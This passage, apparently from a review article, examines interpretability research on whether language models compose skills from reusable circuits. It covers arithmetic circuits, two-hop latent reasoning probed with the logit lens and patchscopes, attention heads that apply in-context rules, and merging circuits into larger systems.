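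Of the six tests, this comes closest to prediction, because it uses the parts to forecast something about the compound. But it forecasts very little. Each layer of Pythia-1.4B receives thousands of connections, so two circuits with no connections in common could still lead to the same five layers. The paper doesn't list the layers chosen from the two circuits, but it reports that fine-tuning on addition and subtraction mostly changed connections in the middle of the network. So five middle layers chosen without looking at any circuit might have worked as well. Layers chosen from the sequence circuit might have too, but the team tried neither.

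### Other evidence from arithmetic

Larger models can solve short mixed problems without special fine-tuning, which avoids the question of what a failing model's circuit means. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for problems such as 2 × 1 + 3 in five models. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 96% right. The study also looked for the circuit that decides which part to calculate first, using a task where the model is given a problem such as 6 + 2 × 5 and has to name 2 × 5. If a model solves mixed problems step by step, it has to make this decision along the way.

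Neither the calculation circuit nor the ordering circuit could fully do the other's task. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't work through the steps as people do, and may compute several terms at once or rely on memorised patterns. Either would be a direct solution. But the two tasks also require different outputs, so a calculation circuit could contain everything needed to choose the first step and still lack the units that output the choice, just as the copy circuit might lack only what it needs to restart a string. The study has no circuits for single operations, so it can't show whether the mixed circuit contains them.

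Circuits, and so their overlap, may reflect the wording of a prompt more than the task. Wu and colleagues found that, for the same grammatical task, different sentence patterns could produce almost entirely different circuits in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' multiplication and compound prompts begin with the same instruction, which could raise the union's overlap with the compound circuit. Kisako and colleagues, however, found relatively similar circuits for problems written in digits and in words, and clearly different ones when the model had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it. In their models, the required operation seems to matter more than the form of the numbers.

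Treating subtraction as a single part may be too coarse. *Modular Arithmetic*, a 2025 paper on how language models add and subtract, identifies separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Intervening on one circuit affects the corresponding digit of the answer. On this account, even 61 − 45 is a compound task. The paper doesn't establish how the model combines the digits, and it doesn't cover multiplication.

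The clearest sign of reuse comes from a simpler task. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, with plain numbers and with variables that stand for numbers. The model must look up the variables' values before adding them. Its activations just before the last block of units were much more alike for two problems with the same underlying sum than for random pairs, whether the problems used numbers or variables. This suggests that attention fetches the values and one adder then handles both kinds of problem. A single adder is enough because it comes after the lookup, and the model can carry plain numbers forward to that point.

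## Two-hop questions and the missing intermediate result

The circuits for two-step arithmetic don't show whether the model computes 16 on the way to (61 − 45) × 45. This is easier to check when the intermediate result is a word. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first arrive at "Texas" and then look up its capital. Researchers call each of these lookups a hop. In general, the model has to get from an input *x* to *g(f(x))*, where *f* is the first step and *g* the second. If it doesn't compute *f(x)* on the way, its circuit for the compound task can't be the circuit for *f* feeding into the circuit for *g*, no matter how many units it shares with them.

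Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied this with 18 compound tasks, including these four:

| First step | Second step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the antonym | Translate into Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Name a film's director | Give the birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Name a park's country | Name the capital | Mount Rainier → United States → Washington, D.C. |
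| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |

Each prompt contains ten solved examples, such as ten films paired with years, and then a new input. It never names the operations or shows an intermediate result, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. Earlier studies used phrases such as "the mother of the singer of", followed by a song. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided these because naming both steps might push the model towards a stepwise method.

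### Right on each step, wrong on both

They first measured how often models fail to combine steps they can do separately. They took the examples on which a model gets both *x → f(x)* and *f(x) → g(f(x))* right in separate prompts, and calculated the share it gets wrong when it has to go straight from *x* to *g(f(x))*. This share is the *compositionality gap*, a term from a 2022 study of GPT-3 by Press and colleagues.

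For Llama 3 (3B), a language model with 3 billion weights, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the 1B version of Llama 3 to 39% in the 405B version, with no improvement between 70B and 405B. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. But o4-mini's score is weak evidence about what a model can do in a single pass, because it could use up to 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning before answering and so could write down the intermediate result.

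Part of the gap probably comes from misreading the task. Someone who sees ten films paired with years might guess that the years relate to the films rather than to their directors. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70B model came much closer to closing it.

These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Greenblatt (2026) tested some newer models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

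| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Missing facts don't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right but did worse than Opus 4 on the compound questions, so its gap is above two thirds.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, does much better. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, again without written reasoning. For one prompt, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got this right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and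 Sol 0%. When the prompt also identified the Danube only through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. The set is small and informal, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports a large improvement on multi-hop lookups. The 2025 figures therefore probably overstate the gap for the strongest current models.

Smaller models still struggle with two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. The best model reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text.

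A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model took both steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that some correct answers didn't follow from the sub-questions, and that models failed to combine correct sub-answers in up to 18% of cases. To find out how a model gets its answer, researchers have to look at its activations.

### Reading the middle layers as words

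At the end of a pass, a language model converts its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers. It shows which word would score highest if the remaining layers did nothing. If a model turns "bogus" into "auténtico" by finding the antonym and then translating it into Spanish, the lens might show "bogus" in the early layers, "authentic" in the middle and "auténtico" at the end.

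Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. An example's score is the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate result reaches at any layer and any position from the input onwards. Some tasks can also be done in a second order, such as translating a word before finding its antonym, and for these the intermediate result of either order counts.

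The study focused on Llama 3 (3B) and on examples where the model answered every step and the compound question correctly. Six tasks had fewer than ten such examples and were excluded, leaving twelve. In the antonym-Spanish task, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish answer. In the film task, the director never became visible before the birth year did. Results also differed between similar tasks, such as adding 10 and then doubling versus adding 100 and then doubling.

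Of all examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this as a sign of two mechanisms, one that computes the intermediate result and one that goes directly to the answer. In four other models, the share ranged from 77% to 85%.

The 82% is less informative than it looks because the middle range of reciprocal ranks, from 0.1 up to 0.5, covers only ranks 3 to 10 in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries. Even if the ranks formed no groups and were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, with as many examples between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, about 86% of the examples would fall at one extreme or the other. The contrast between tasks is better evidence, since nearly every antonym-Spanish example had a visible intermediate result and almost no film example did.

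The visibility of intermediate steps was also only weakly related to success. Across tasks, the average score accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy (*r*² = 0.22). The intermediate result was often visible even when the model got the compound answer wrong. So the model can find the antonym and still fail to translate it, or answer correctly with no sign of an intermediate result.

### A shortcut through vector space

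To explain why a model composes some tasks and not others, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at how the model represents words. Each input word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and each possible output word has a vector too. They suggest that a model can skip the intermediate result if the same shift leads from every input's vector to its answer's vector.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate this. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their directors' birth years have the vectors (5, 4) and (4, 5). Adding (4, 4) to either film gives its answer, so the network doesn't need to represent the director. Now suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their translated antonyms have (−3, 4) and (4, −3). The first word needs a shift of (−4, 4) and the second a shift of (4, −4). No single shift works for both, so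 the network has to do something more complicated.

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the best shift on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. They measured the fit by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and correct vectors point in the same direction. The better the shift fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate result was, with an *r*² of 0.65 and an average of 0.66 over five models.

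The relationship is strong, but it rests on only twelve tasks for Llama 3 (3B), and three of those are antonyms followed by translation. A good fit also doesn't mean the shift gives the right answer. Suppose the birth years of the two films have the vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10). The best single shift is (10, 10), which takes each film to the *other* film's year, but the cosine similarity is still 0.995 because the two years point in almost the same direction. If the vectors for years are close together in a real model, any task that ends in a year will seem to fit a shift well.

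Another of the paper's results is compatible with this explanation. A shift's fit to the second step alone, such as going from a director to a birth year, predicts how visible the intermediate result is almost as well (*r*² = 0.51), while its fit to the first step alone predicts almost none of the variation (*r*² = 0.02). The type of answer may therefore matter more than whether the model has a shortcut for the whole task. Counting how often the shift lands nearest to the correct year would help to separate the two explanations.

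Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitive operations are whatever its training has led it to represent well, and that it composes the rest. Going from a film to its director's birth year could then be a primitive operation for the model, although people see two steps in it. In that case, an experimenter searching for "director" and "birth year" circuits would be looking for parts the model doesn't use for this task.

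### Hidden or absent?

All of this assumes that the logit lens would reveal an intermediate result if one existed. The lens reads activations only in terms of output words, and a network may store a result in some other form. This problem is especially likely in the film task, because Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for the first token of each result. For Martin Scorsese, that might be "Martin", and a model could represent the director without favouring that word. By contrast, the lens is well suited to detecting antonyms, which are ordinary English words.

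One of their two replies is a second decoding method, a *patchscope*, which copies an activation into a different prompt and runs the rest of the model. In that prompt, each token appears twice, so the model tends to repeat whatever the copied activation represents. Intermediate results were visible in mostly the same tasks. But the relationship between their visibility and the fit of the shift weakened, from an *r*² of 0.65 to 0.30, so the geometric account depends partly on the decoder.

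They also reply with an intervention. The model had to find a word's antonym and translate it, into German in one run and into Spanish in another, and they copied an activation from the German run into the Spanish run. Suppose the German run starts from "philosophical", whose antonym in their data is "practical", and the Spanish run starts from "bogus". If the activation holds the intermediate result and the model uses it, the Spanish run's answer should move from "auténtico" towards "práctico", which neither run would have produced alone.

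On average, the intervention lowered the score for the original Spanish answer by 0.95 and raised the score for the Spanish translation of the other antonym by 0.20. The score for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. These results are fairly good evidence that the model uses the antonym it has computed. The effects were smaller in the tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive. They were larger in examples with a visible intermediate result than in those without one. In the two addition-and-doubling tasks, the intervention mainly transferred the final answer, which is no evidence that the model computes an intermediate sum.

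The intervention is much less informative about cases where the lens finds no intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick took activations from examples with a visible intermediate result and inserted them at the layer and position where such results are usually clearest. If a model stores the director elsewhere or in another form, the intervention would miss it. The film task also has no partner task with the same first step, whereas the Spanish and German tasks share one. Researchers could add a task that asks for the birthplace of a film's director. They could then insert activations from a birthplace question about one film into a birth-year question about another, and check whether the answer becomes the birth year of the first film's director.

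Newer decoders also find things that the logit lens misses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that both the logit lens and the newer J-lens can find some of the intermediate values that a model stores during a pass, and that the J-lens does it better. The logit lens's failure to find the director is therefore a reason to suspect that the model answers the question directly, but it doesn't establish that.

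A model may also answer directly by memorisation if the input and the answer often occur together in training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" often enough to guess the answer. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

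### Second steps that start too late

In an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found more consistent signs of stepwise processing, using prompts that name both steps. They built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To filter out shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model still gave the right answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of".

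They decoded activations with a patchscope, which prompts the model to describe them. In six models, they found the intermediate result at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. When Llama 3 (8B), which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate result first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When it answered incorrectly despite getting both steps right separately, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

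This fits the idea that a second step needs later layers, and it suggests how the process fails. If John Lennon appears late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one and continued the pass from there, which let the model use its early layers again. This *back-patching* produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and position.

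However, Biran and colleagues counted a case as fixed if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Copying activations from unrelated questions between the same pairs of layers would show how many were luck. The researchers describe back-patching as a method of analysis, not a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which.

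*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence for the same explanation, from an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The training data stated every fact on its own, but used only some of them in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had appeared in two-hop training. If it hadn't, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network could state the fact itself.

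By layer 5, the network had the intermediate result in both situations. To check whether the network used this result, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation carrying it with one from a different fact leading to the same entity. Late in training, the network usually still answered correctly, so it represented the entity the same way whichever fact led to it. The problem was in the upper layers, which for a single fact only turn the answer found by the lower layers into an output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they learn to do this only for facts that were used as the second fact in training.

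The primitive circuit for the second fact sits too low in the network, so the compound task needs a second copy higher up. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal activations, which substantially raised accuracy on the failing questions. They also tried a *looped* network, which runs the same four layers twice so that the second step can use the same circuit as the first. It learned to answer every type of two-hop question.

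The need for a second copy may also explain why, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained further on invented facts failed to combine two of them but could combine one with a natural fact. No training text links an invented fact to the final answer, so these successes can't come from a memorised shortcut. The models may have learned usable copies of natural facts in their upper layers from ordinary training text, though the experiment doesn't test this.

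Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* discusses rumours that Astra, one of the strongest models, has a looped design. Subramani suggests that this could explain Astra's results, because each loop would give the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. But depth isn't the only limit. Greenblatt found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as meaningless filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60%. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers.

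### Two routes to Austin

A model can use both a stepwise method and a direct one on the same question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found signs of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, when it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers trained a separate, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often respond to a single concept, such as Texas or state capitals. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. In one path, Dallas led to Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. Because features don't have to correspond to output words, this method can detect intermediate results that the logit lens would miss.

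The traced paths describe the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked them in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This meets the test for showing that the model uses an intermediate result. Because they changed the state features rather than the whole activation, they are less likely to have also transferred the city.

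The team concludes that this two-step process coexists with shortcut reasoning, which goes from Dallas to Austin without Texas. They picked this example from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One prompt about Dallas also can't show how often models take both routes. But if models often do, sorting examples by whether the intermediate result is visible is too simple. The answer may depend only partly on a visible "Texas", and a film question may rely to some extent on the director even when no director is visible.

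Longer chains also suggest that steps overlap. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a patchscope on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 (8B), the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, consistent with the order Biran and colleagues saw.

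Mask searches tend to drop redundant routes, so a search on questions like the one about Dallas could keep the shortcut and lose the route through Texas. The resulting circuit would be faithful but might share little with the circuits for finding a city's state or a state's capital, even though the full model uses both steps.

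## A single circuit that applies rules learned from examples

In the experiments so far, the networks had learned each operation in training, such as reversing a string or naming a country's capital. A network can also learn an operation from examples in its input. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traced how a small transformer does this with made-up functions. A symbol such as S can stand for one function in one problem and a different function in the next, so the network can't learn a separate circuit for S in training.

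### Made-up functions

One problem gives the network four facts:

- A = red
- B = blue
- D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

It then has to work out A S B. In the last fact, S gives the colour of the symbol after it, then the colour of the one before it, then the colour of the one after it again, so the correct output is blue red blue.

Each problem has three or four colour assignments and two to four function definitions, using six colours and nine symbols. A function takes one or two symbols and produces two to five colours. The network is an encoder-decoder transformer with two layers in each half and eight attention heads per layer, and it represents each symbol as 128 numbers. After 50 passes through 10,000 random training problems, it solved 94% of 2,000 new ones.

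The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the test problems combined symbols and functions in new ways, but the functions themselves may have appeared in training. Only 64 different functions are possible with at most two arguments and five output colours. The training problems contained at least 20,000 definitions, so the network saw each function hundreds of times on average and could have learned a separate circuit for each.

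A second network makes that explanation unlikely. It had three layers in each half and four heads per layer, and Tang and colleagues trained it on functions with up to five arguments and 16 output colours. About 150 billion functions with five arguments and 16 outputs are possible, far too many to store, yet the network got 96.0% right. Its circuit was much the same as the first network's.

### Six attention heads

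An attention head gives each position a query, a key and a value, which are all short lists of numbers. To update one position, it compares that position's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j* it can draw on, and adds up the values in proportion to how well they match:

Σ softmax(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √16) · *v*ⱼ.

The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The 16 is the length of the queries and keys in this network. If one key matches far better than the rest, the head in effect copies from that position alone.

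Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and named six heads after what they do.

| Head | Location | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive-Retrieval | Encoder, layer 2 | In "B S D = pink blue pink", copies D's position to pink and B's position to blue |
| Function-Retrieval | Encoder, layer 2 | Copies S's position to the same colours |
| Question-Broadcast | Encoder, layer 1 | Copies the positions of A and B in the question to A and B in the facts |
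| Primitive-Pairing | Encoder, layer 2 | Passes those positions on to red and blue |
| RHS-Scanner | Decoder, layer 1 | Goes through "pink blue pink" and picks up the position stored with each colour |
| Output | Decoder, layer 2 | Finds the colour that has the same position in the question, and writes it |

The two retrieval heads turn the definition into a list of positions. Pink is D's colour, and D is in position 3 of "B S D". The heads copy the positions of both D and S in the whole text, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the network subtracts one position from the other to find that D comes right after S. "Pink blue pink" then becomes 3, 1, 3.

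Meanwhile, the Question-Broadcast and Primitive-Pairing heads label each colour with the position of its symbol in the new question. In "A S B", A is in position 1 and B is in position 3, so red is labelled 1 and blue 3. The decoder goes through 3, 1, 3 and writes blue, red, blue.

An earlier version of the paper, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), expresses the procedure as a short program. In plain words, it does this:

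```
for each colour in "pink blue pink":
    find the symbol with that colour      D, B, D
    find its position in "B S D"          3, 1, 3
    find the symbol there in "A S B"      B, A, B
    write that symbol's colour            blue, red, blue
```

The encoder does the position lookups for all the symbols at once. Only the loop repeats, running once for each colour the decoder writes. Because the network attaches the question's positions directly to the colours, it never has to build the string B A B.

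The program starts with the right definition already selected, but a real problem has up to four definitions. In one of the paper's examples, the RHS-Scanner Head attends to the first output colour of what appear to be three different definitions. The Function-Retrieval Head copies the function symbol along with its position, so the network could use that to pick the definition that matches the question, but Tang and colleagues don't test this.

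### Ablations and a position swap

To find the heads that supply the Output Head's keys, the team ablated the direct contributions of all encoder heads except one and checked whether the Output Head still attended to the right colour. This test works when several heads carry copies of the same information, since any one copy is enough, but it fails when a later head needs two different pieces of information, such as the positions of D and S. In those cases, the team ablated one head at a time.

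With only the two retrieval heads left in the encoder, information about positions in the definition still reached the Output Head. Ablating either retrieval head disrupted this. Ablating the Question-Broadcast Head and a similar head removed information about the question's positions from the Primitive-Pairing Head.

These ablations are good evidence for how position information travels, but they don't measure how well the circuit solves problems. Removing any single head made no significant difference to the network's accuracy, because other heads do similar work. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the six heads with everything else ablated, so their faithfulness is unknown.

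The team then tried to steer the network by swapping the positions of A and B inside the Question-Broadcast Head. In the example, this labels red as 3 and blue as 1, so the answer should change from blue red blue to red blue red. The Output Head's attention shifted to the swapped colour as predicted. Shuffling positions at random did not have this effect.

The final answers changed much less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, although nearly every answer with two arguments would have been wrong if the edit had fully controlled the output. The swap therefore supports the account of how the Output Head selects a colour, but other heads often still supply the right one. Tang and colleagues had already found two other decoder heads that perform part of the same function.

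### One procedure for every function

If this account is right, searches for the circuits for S and for any other function should find the same heads. Of the four possible answers, this is closest to one general circuit. Overlap and coverage would both be perfect because every function uses the same heads, not because the network reuses a stored circuit for each function. Functions would differ in the list of positions that the network works out from each problem. That list is in the activations, so a mask would not show it, because a mask records only which units are active.

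The team also looked for *function vectors*, activation patterns that represent a whole task and can make a model do it when inserted. Linear probes at every position identified the function no better than chance. This fits the circuit, which spreads the rule 3, 1, 3 over three colours. Still, chance accuracy is a little surprising, because even one stored position narrows down the possible functions. The paper doesn't explain how the team labelled the functions for this test.

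The procedure generalizes only within a narrow format. When the team moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy dropped to chance. Each question also contains just one function, so the network never has to apply one function to the output of another.

### Do language models work this way?

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe the closest counterpart in a large model. They gave Llama 3 (70B) two examples of a pattern, such as "sun map sun" and "pen cup pen", and then an unfinished one, such as "key dog". The model completed 95% of such patterns correctly.

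They found three groups of attention heads. Early heads represent each word mainly by its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads find the word that has that role. As in the small network, the circuit mostly separates a word's role from the word itself, but the early and middle heads also carry some information about the words. Unlike in the small network, function vectors seem to be involved, since the heads that predict the next role are largely the same ones that produce these vectors (*r* = 0.82).

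*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same three groups of heads in smaller models and tested what the examples contribute. With one example of an ABA pattern, Gemma 2 (2B) got 17% right. Copying the activations of these heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%. Even with no examples, copying the activations of just 16 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and the model completed the same unfinished pattern differently depending on which rule the copied activations came from. So the circuit is already there, and the examples determine which rule it applies. The experiment covers only two rules, ABA and ABB, so it has much less variety than Tang and colleagues' problems.

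Small networks can use different methods from large ones. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on these two rules alone. The networks developed the early heads that identify roles, but not the other two groups. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations at the last position until the right word could be read out.

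Li and Webb's results also suggest that Tang and colleagues' varied training problems favoured a general procedure. Li and Webb swapped the role information inside their networks and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words, this happened in 5% of cases after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. The networks trained on two rules first learned a statistical shortcut, which was replaced only after much longer training.

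Small and large models match more closely on another task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that had to label sentences "foo" or "bar" after seeing examples. About twenty heads attach each example's category to its label, and about ninety later heads compare the new sentence's category with the examples' categories and copy the matching label. Tang and colleagues' circuit matches positions in a similar way, but with many fewer heads. A small transformer trained from scratch developed the same parts, but the part that switches the matching on and off appeared only when training penalised unnecessary matching.

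### Combining two skills from examples

A language model can also combine a rule from the prompt with a skill it already has. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2 (9B) sums that were all off by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. With 16 examples, the model continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt with ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

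This suggests that the model adds as usual and that separate heads then add one. However, the replacement activations come from a prompt where the ordinary sum is correct, so they could account for part of the effect. A further test avoids this problem. On prompts like "2=2, 3=?", which involve no addition, inserting the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones pushed the model towards answering 4. The +1 step therefore works without the addition step, as a reusable part should.

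Combining two steps is harder when the model has to learn both from the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on nine compound tasks. In one, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words". The examples in the prompt show each operation separately ("\* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", and "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad") and sometimes both together. The model then has to turn "\* Rich Humble #" into "Proud Poor".

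More examples of the compound task raised accuracy, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered it. When the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama (13B) fell by 7.5%. The models often did only one of the two operations, and did so more often when given more examples of that operation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match the question to examples that look similar, without identifying it as a combination of two operations.

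Showing the intermediate result in the compound examples helped some models and hurt others. One model correctly turned "\* Grow Respect #" into "Shrink Disrespect #", but then applied both operations again instead of just swapping the words. The team got better results by also labelling every example with the steps it showed and marking the missing steps with question marks. These are average accuracies with 30 examples of each operation and two of the compound task:

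| Model | Answers only | With intermediate results | With labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (13B) | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Mistral (8x7B) | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Labelled steps worked better than answers alone in 11 of the 12 models. Tang and colleagues' network didn't need such labels, because its training problems always had the same format. Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5. Models have improved rapidly on two-hop questions since then, which suggests that newer ones may need less help.

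Training can also teach a network to use examples of the parts. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to compute *b* to the power *aˣ*, keeping only the remainder after division by 59. The networks had to infer *a* and *b* from examples. Some networks saw prompts with examples of *aˣ*, then of *bˣ*, then of the compound task. Others saw the same kinds of examples, but never the parts and the compound task in the same prompt.

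Networks trained with 10 examples of each part and 4 of the compound task could often solve the compound task for pairs of *a* and *b* that had not occurred together in training, even before seeing a compound example with the new pair. Probes could also read the intermediate value *aˣ* (in the reduced form the second step needs) from their middle layers much better than from those of the other networks. These networks seem to rely on what they learn from the examples of the parts, because they failed when those examples used a different *a* and *b* from the compound task. In the same test, networks trained with 4 examples of each part and 16 of the compound task improved slightly as they saw more compound examples, so they seem to have learned a direct solution alongside the stepwise one.

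## Building a larger system by joining circuits

The experiments so far test whether the circuits a network learns for compound tasks consist of the circuits it learns for primitive ones. An engineer can also ask whether it is possible to cut primitive circuits out of a network and join them into a system that does more than any one of them.

Whether circuits can be joined to do a compound task is a separate question from whether the original network combines them. An engineer could run a circuit for reversing and give its output string to a circuit for shifting, and this would work even if the original network solved the compound task directly. The damage in the string-edit unions shows that merging masks can be a poor way to join circuits, but the network could still combine the same operations in some other way.

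### Two grammar circuits in one mask

The simplest test is to put two circuits into one mask and check that both still work. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-2 small. Its search method, DiscoGP, learns one mask over the weights and another over the connections between components, and sets everything outside the masks to zero.

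Unlike the other mask searches described here, DiscoGP also has a loss term that falls as the rest of the network, with the circuit removed, gets closer to guessing. This pushes the search to include backup routes, which a size penalty alone would tend to remove. For the Mary-and-John sentences, DiscoGP found a circuit that chose the right name every time using 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the connections. The rest of the network was right 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

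For the merging test, the team used circuits for six grammar tasks, each a choice between two words. Two tasks involve choosing a pronoun, such as "herself" or "themselves" after "Susan revealed". The other four concern nouns after "this" or "those", as in "Laurie hasn't lifted those cacti". The team merged every pair of circuits by plain union and tested each merged circuit on both tasks.

Over the 30 results, accuracy averages 93.3%, compared with 96.8% for the six circuits run alone. The circuit for "herself" or "themselves" lost the most accuracy, falling from 100% to 80.3% after it was merged with the circuit for irregular nouns like "cacti". When two noun circuits were merged, neither lost more than 6 points. The noun circuits perform similar tasks and share some of their weights. The one for regular nouns has an IoU of about 5% to 6% with each of the other three, compared with about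 0.1% expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues call this the first successful composition of circuits outside toy networks. But they tested each union only on tasks its member circuits could already do.

The unions still did much better than those for string edits, possibly for several reasons. Zero ablation sets removed units to zero, so none of them supplies average values from one of the two tasks. The circuits are also far smaller. And a disturbance is less likely to change a choice between two words than a whole string, because it matters only if it changes which word scores higher.

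### Balancing dense and sparse circuits

Wei and colleagues used DiscoGP to extract 39 circuits from HuBERT, one for each of 15 English vowels and 24 consonants, and joined them into a system that transcribes syllables. Their recordings come from a collection of 10,329 syllables spoken by 20 people. Each syllable has one consonant and one vowel in either order, such as "ba" or "ab".

Each circuit gives a yes-or-no output for a single property, such as whether the syllable contains the vowel "ee", and has its own confidence threshold. To choose between two vowels, the system picks the one whose circuit exceeds its threshold by more, or outputs "other" if neither circuit exceeds its threshold.

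Wei and colleagues have a remedy for each of the two problems they found with plain unions, interference and unequal density. For density, they rescale the circuits. Suppose two circuits keep fractions *d*₁ and *d*₂ of the weights in some matrix. The target density is the geometric mean of the two,

*t* = √(*d*₁ · *d*₂),

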